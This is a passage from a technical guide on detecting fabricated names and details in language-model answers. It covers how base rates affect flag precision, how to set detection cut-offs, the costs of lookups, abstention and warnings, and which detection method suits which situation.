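The share of flags that are right depends as much on the mix of real and invented names as on the detector, so a figure from a balanced test set is a poor guide to ordinary use. Mason and Anand warn that cut-offs tuned on their evenly split questions will not transfer directly. The mix can vary widely, and in *HalluScan* the share of wrong answers was 37 times as high in one subject area as in another.

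The same effect applies to better detectors. The linear probe caught 65% of fabrications with a 10% false alarm rate. If half of the details were fabricated, 87% of its flags would be correct, but if only one in twenty was, 25% would be.

A user can estimate the share of names that are invented in real use by looking up a random sample of 50 or 100 of them. The test set cannot be used for this estimate, because the tester decided how many invented names to include.

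### Setting the cut-off

To set a cut-off for a chosen false alarm rate, the tester sorts the scores of the real names and places the cut-off so that this share of them scores above it. For a rate of 10% with 100 real names, the cut-off falls just below the tenth-highest score. The catch rate is the share of invented names that score above the cut-off. Methods that use few samples produce many tied scores, so the chosen rate may not be exactly achievable.

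The right rate depends on what happens after a flag.

**Looking the name up.** A false alarm wastes only the time of a lookup, so a low cut-off makes sense. Suppose a lookup takes two minutes and an invention that slips through wastes two hours. A lookup is then worth doing whenever the chance that the name is invented is above 1 in 60, or 1.7%. If 50 of 1,000 names are invented, the chance is far above that level for flagged names and slightly below it, at 1.3%, for unflagged ones. The user can look up the 230 flagged names and skip the rest. If 200 are invented, even the unflagged names are worth looking up, so the detector saves no work, but the user can still use it to decide which names to check first.

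A program that abstains by replacing every flagged answer with "I can't confirm this" also withholds the true ones. In the example with 50 inventions, it would suppress 190 answers about real things to stop 40 fabrications. A stricter cut-off that catches 50% of inventions and flags 2% of real names would suppress 19 answers about real things to stop 25 fabrications. On a set of hard factual questions, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* found that meaningfully reducing fabrications meant giving up about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider too large a loss for practical use.

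Warning the reader leaves the answer visible, so a detector that triggers warnings can have more false alarms than one that makes the model abstain. But if five in six warnings are wrong, readers will probably start to ignore them. A warning is more useful if it includes the doubtful detail and the reason for doubt, for example "five samples gave four different founding years".

A team that can check only a fixed number of answers doesn't need a cut-off, because it can rank the answers by suspicion and check from the top, as in Mason and Anand's simulation.

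### Choosing a method

Access to the model and the length of the answers decide most of the choice.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to do with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| One important name, any chat service | Ask in a fresh session whether it exists, then look it up whatever the reply | – |
| A few short details, any chat service | Five to ten samples, compared by eye | Look the detail up |
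| A list of references | Search a publication index; ask for the authors in fresh sessions if the index may not cover the field | Remove the reference unless someone finds it |
| Thousands of short answers, with token probabilities | Entropy of a single answer first, then samples for the most suspicious | Look up as many as time allows |
| A long text from a chat service | Questions about each claim, several times each | Warn, or remove the claim |
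| A constant stream of long text from an open model | A linear probe | Highlight the words as they appear |

If an index is available, sampling is rarely worthwhile for the reference list, because searching the index with a program costs less than several model calls. The entropy score is a poor choice for references because of the reversal that Mason and Anand report.

Methods that take less computation are worth trying first. Li and colleagues found that repeated sampling consistently took the most computation but did not always detect more. In their table, perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat semantic entropy on every model. A tester can run both on the same 200 names and keep perplexity if its misses and false alarms are similar.

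Most of these studies used open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and none used the leading commercial models of 2026. Those models probably decline more often and invent less, which changes both the scores and the share of inventions. The test therefore has to use the same model, prompt and sampling settings that the user will work with, and the user should repeat it when the provider replaces the model.
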